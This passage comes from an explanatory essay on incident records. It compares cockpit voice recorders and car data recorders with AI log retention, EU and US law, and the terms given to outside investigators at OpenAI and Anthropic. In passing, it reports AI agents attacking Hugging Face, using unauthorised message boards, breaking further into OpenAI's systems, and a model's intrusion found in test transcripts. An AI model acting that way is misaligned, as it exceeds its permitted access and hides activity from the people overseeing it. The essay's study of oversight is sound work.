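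If OpenAI had kept each transcript as a hash chain and regularly saved its latest hash and entry number somewhere the container resets did not affect, the investigators could have found which transcripts had lost entries and estimated how many were gone. They still could not have recovered the lost entries, apart from whatever the agents had posted on the board.

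## Who keeps the records, for how long, and who may read them?

Hash chains and numbered entries don't help an investigator if the company has deleted the record or refuses to share it. Aviation authorities settled retention and access through a bargain with pilots. Airlines must record their crews and accident investigators may listen, but the law restricts who else may hear the recordings and how they may use them. AI companies still make most decisions about keeping and sharing records themselves.

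### The aviation bargain

American law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings to the public. The agency publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Someone suing an airline can ask a court for more, but the judge must first review the material in private and find that a fair trial requires it. The FAA's regulations bar it from using a voice recording to fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Under ICAO standards, a country may use recordings for purposes other than accident investigation only if the responsible authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

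These protections give pilots less reason to erase recordings to protect their privacy, as the captain of TWA flight 841 said he usually did. But they also require outsiders to trust the investigators' transcript, as the petitioners in the Air India case have found. That is easier to accept when the investigators don't work for the airline, and when the pilots' union, the manufacturer and the regulator all help write the transcript.

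### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

The right to listen to a recording is of little use if the recorder has already taped over the event. In 2008 the FAA raised the minimum recording time from 30 minutes to two hours and gave airlines until 2012 to refit their aircraft. Unless somebody had erased it, a two-hour recording would have included the sound of the TWA dive.

A two-hour cockpit voice recording is still too short if nobody realises at once that an event was serious. Late on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, instead of the runway beside it. The Airbus descended to about 60 feet before it climbed away, then landed safely on a second approach. By the time the airline's senior managers understood how close it had come to disaster, the aircraft had flown again and its voice recorder had recorded over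 the approach. The pilots told investigators they had believed they were lined up with the runway. The flight data could confirm the aircraft's path, but only the lost recording could have shown whether either pilot had voiced a doubt at the time.

The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders the following year. The FAA adopted that length in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026). Congress had ordered the change in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026). The rule covers airline aircraft built on or after 16 May 2025, and other large airliner types with at least 30 passenger seats. Deadlines for smaller aircraft follow in 2027 and 2029. AVweb puts the extra cost at up to about $5,209 per aircraft. The 2024 Act gives operators until 2030 to refit existing airliners. ICAO and the European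 Union had already required 25 hours on new aircraft weighing more than 27 tonnes.

### Recorders in cars

Many cars carry an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. American rules don't require every car to have one, but they specify what any recorder must store. The usual recording period before a crash was five seconds until regulators decided in December 2024 to extend it to 20. A 2015 federal law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else generally needs the owner's consent or a court's permission to read it, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations. The European Union has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but the data must not identify the vehicle or its owner.

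An event data recorder doesn't necessarily show whether a person or a computer was driving. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane, therefore requires another device, called a data storage system for automated driving. It makes a time-stamped entry when the automated system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre, and when the driver overrides the system. These entries could confirm or refute a driver's claim that the car was driving itself when it crashed. They couldn't explain why the car failed to brake, because the regulation doesn't require a record of everything the car's sensors detected.

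Carmakers may hold far more detailed data, as Tesla did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 a Model S using Tesla's Autopilot system drove through a junction at Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver said he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and asked for the car's data from around the time of the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the data. The plaintiffs hired an expert, who recovered it from a chip in the wrecked car. The chip showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla later acknowledged that the data was on its servers but denied hiding it deliberately. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's answer only because the chip had survived and they could afford to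 have an expert read it.

In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

### How long AI companies keep logs

The travel company that runs the hotel agent can keep its own transcripts for as long as it likes, subject to privacy law. The company that supplies the model may also have a copy, but usually not for long. Under their 2025 terms for business API customers, OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted inputs and outputs within 30 days. Both could keep material for longer if the law required it, and Anthropic kept for up to two years any inputs and outputs it had flagged as breaking its rules. Under its consumer terms, Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if users let it train on them.

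People notice a plane crash sooner than they notice many mistakes by an AI agent, so thirty days of records may be too short for an agent, even though it is much longer than 25 hours. If in January the hotel agent books the wrong night for a stay in April, the customer may discover the error only on arrival, after the model supplier has deleted its copy.

Some business customers can get a zero-retention contract, under which the supplier doesn't store the text after the model has answered. This protects confidential information but also removes a check on the travel company. If somebody there changed Friday's price in the transcript, an investigator would have no supplier's copy to compare it with and would need the hotel's records.

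The supplier could keep a hash of each input and output instead of the text. If the travel company later produced its transcript, an investigator could check it against the hashes. The supplier would have to add a secret random value to each text before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short text, such as a price, and test the guess against the hash.

### What the law requires

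The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

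For most high-risk systems, Article 12 describes what the logs should be useful for rather than listing what they must contain. A provider could therefore keep logs for six months and still lack the exact input or sampling settings an investigator would need for a replay.

Under Article 73, a provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, or 10 if somebody has died. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule is similar to an airline's duty to leave wreckage alone. It matters because a developer's first instinct after an incident is often to fix the model or its system prompt.

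These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 73 will have little practical effect before those dates, because the postponement also covers the rules that define a high-risk system. The hotel agent would probably never count as high-risk.

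American state laws on the most advanced models focus on developers' safety plans and incident reports. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to keep the transcripts of deployed models for a set period. California does require a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Developers will need records to show the auditors, but an audit requirement does not itself set how long they must keep the log of a particular run.

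### The privacy case against keeping everything

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and relationships, and companies give agents access to their email and files. The longer a company keeps this material, the more of it a thief or a curious employee can read. European data-protection law therefore allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires.

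Courts can also demand logs in cases unrelated to any accident. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had chosen to delete. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, even though the users were not parties to the case. AI users have nothing comparable to the specific legal protection that pilots have against many such uses of their recorded conversations.

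Keeping logs for longer may also bring diminishing returns. Suppose half of all serious complaints arrive within 30 days of a run, and half of the remainder arrive in each further 30 days. The share that arrives while the log still exists, if a company keeps it for d days, is

S(d) = 1 − 2^(−d/30)

This gives a share of 50% if logs are kept for 30 days and about 98% if they are kept for 180. Keeping them for 360 days instead of 180 would raise the share by less than two percentage points and double the private material in storage.

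The incidents that take longest to find may be the most important. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after six months, it could not have found its model's January intrusion in August. Keeping those transcripts probably raised fewer privacy concerns because they came from tests rather than from customers. It therefore makes sense to keep test records for years and customers' conversations for a much shorter time. It also makes sense to stop deleting records as soon as somebody reports a problem. Legal limits on who can read customers' logs, and why, would make it easier to justify keeping them longer.

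### The terms outside investigators get

The NTSB can demand evidence from an airline, whereas outside investigators of AI incidents have mostly needed the developer's permission. The terms vary considerably:

| Engagement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied | Could redact any non-public information |
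| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but could redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | May request redactions of confidential information |

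Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face, including one that OpenAI asked them to add. OpenAI chose the period they would investigate, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which had begun in May, or how agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

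The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could request data and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. It supplied the larger set of transcripts only for the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but a less willing company could have left them with the smaller set and a mistaken understanding of some events.

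OpenAI also restricted what the investigators could publish. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others, which readers can't check against the agents' own words. The investigators won the right to describe the terms of their work, and they stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

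Anthropic's terms for outside review changed during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of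 their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

A company that gives up its veto over a reviewer's conclusions can still withhold the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is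 missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

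Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

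The rule on conversations has some merit, because an employee may misremember and Apollo would have to look for corroboration. But it gives OpenAI a say over its employees' accounts, a power no airline has over what a pilot tells the NTSB. If an employee described a warning that managers had ignored, and no record of it survived, OpenAI could keep the description out of the report by declining to confirm it.

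### Can an invited investigator be independent?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that OpenAI had chosen who investigated the Hugging Face attack and what the investigators saw. They accepted that there might be good reasons for some of the limits but argued that a company with so much at stake should not set them. They pointed out that an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the period that OpenAI let the investigators examine.

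In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued more broadly against relying on METR, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR. He quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argued that METR would probably have to stand aside under the rules for financial auditors.

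METR accepts part of this criticism. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Apart from the free credits, they took no payment from OpenAI. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had also warned against treating its work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

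These disclosures make METR's work more credible, but they don't remove the incentive. An investigator who wants to be invited back is more likely to avoid some questions or soften a criticism than to invent a fact, and readers would find those choices hard to detect. On the other hand, the investigators reached OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An official inquiry with stronger powers might have started much later, after OpenAI had lost or changed some of the evidence.

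Jackson and Ford report that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agrees that the public should not have to depend on companies inviting investigators in. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way yet to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements it can't examine. If she is right, even a fully independent evaluator would not be enough while most of the evidence stayed secret.

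The NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the November pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the pilot and thought the four organisations were good choices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems.

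Confidential disclosure to a public body might get around some of the secrecy. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. On 4 December the company had refused an earlier request because the material was commercially sensitive. Byrne replied the same day that this justified keeping the report unpublished, but not withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He gave Anthropic until 11 December to provide a copy.
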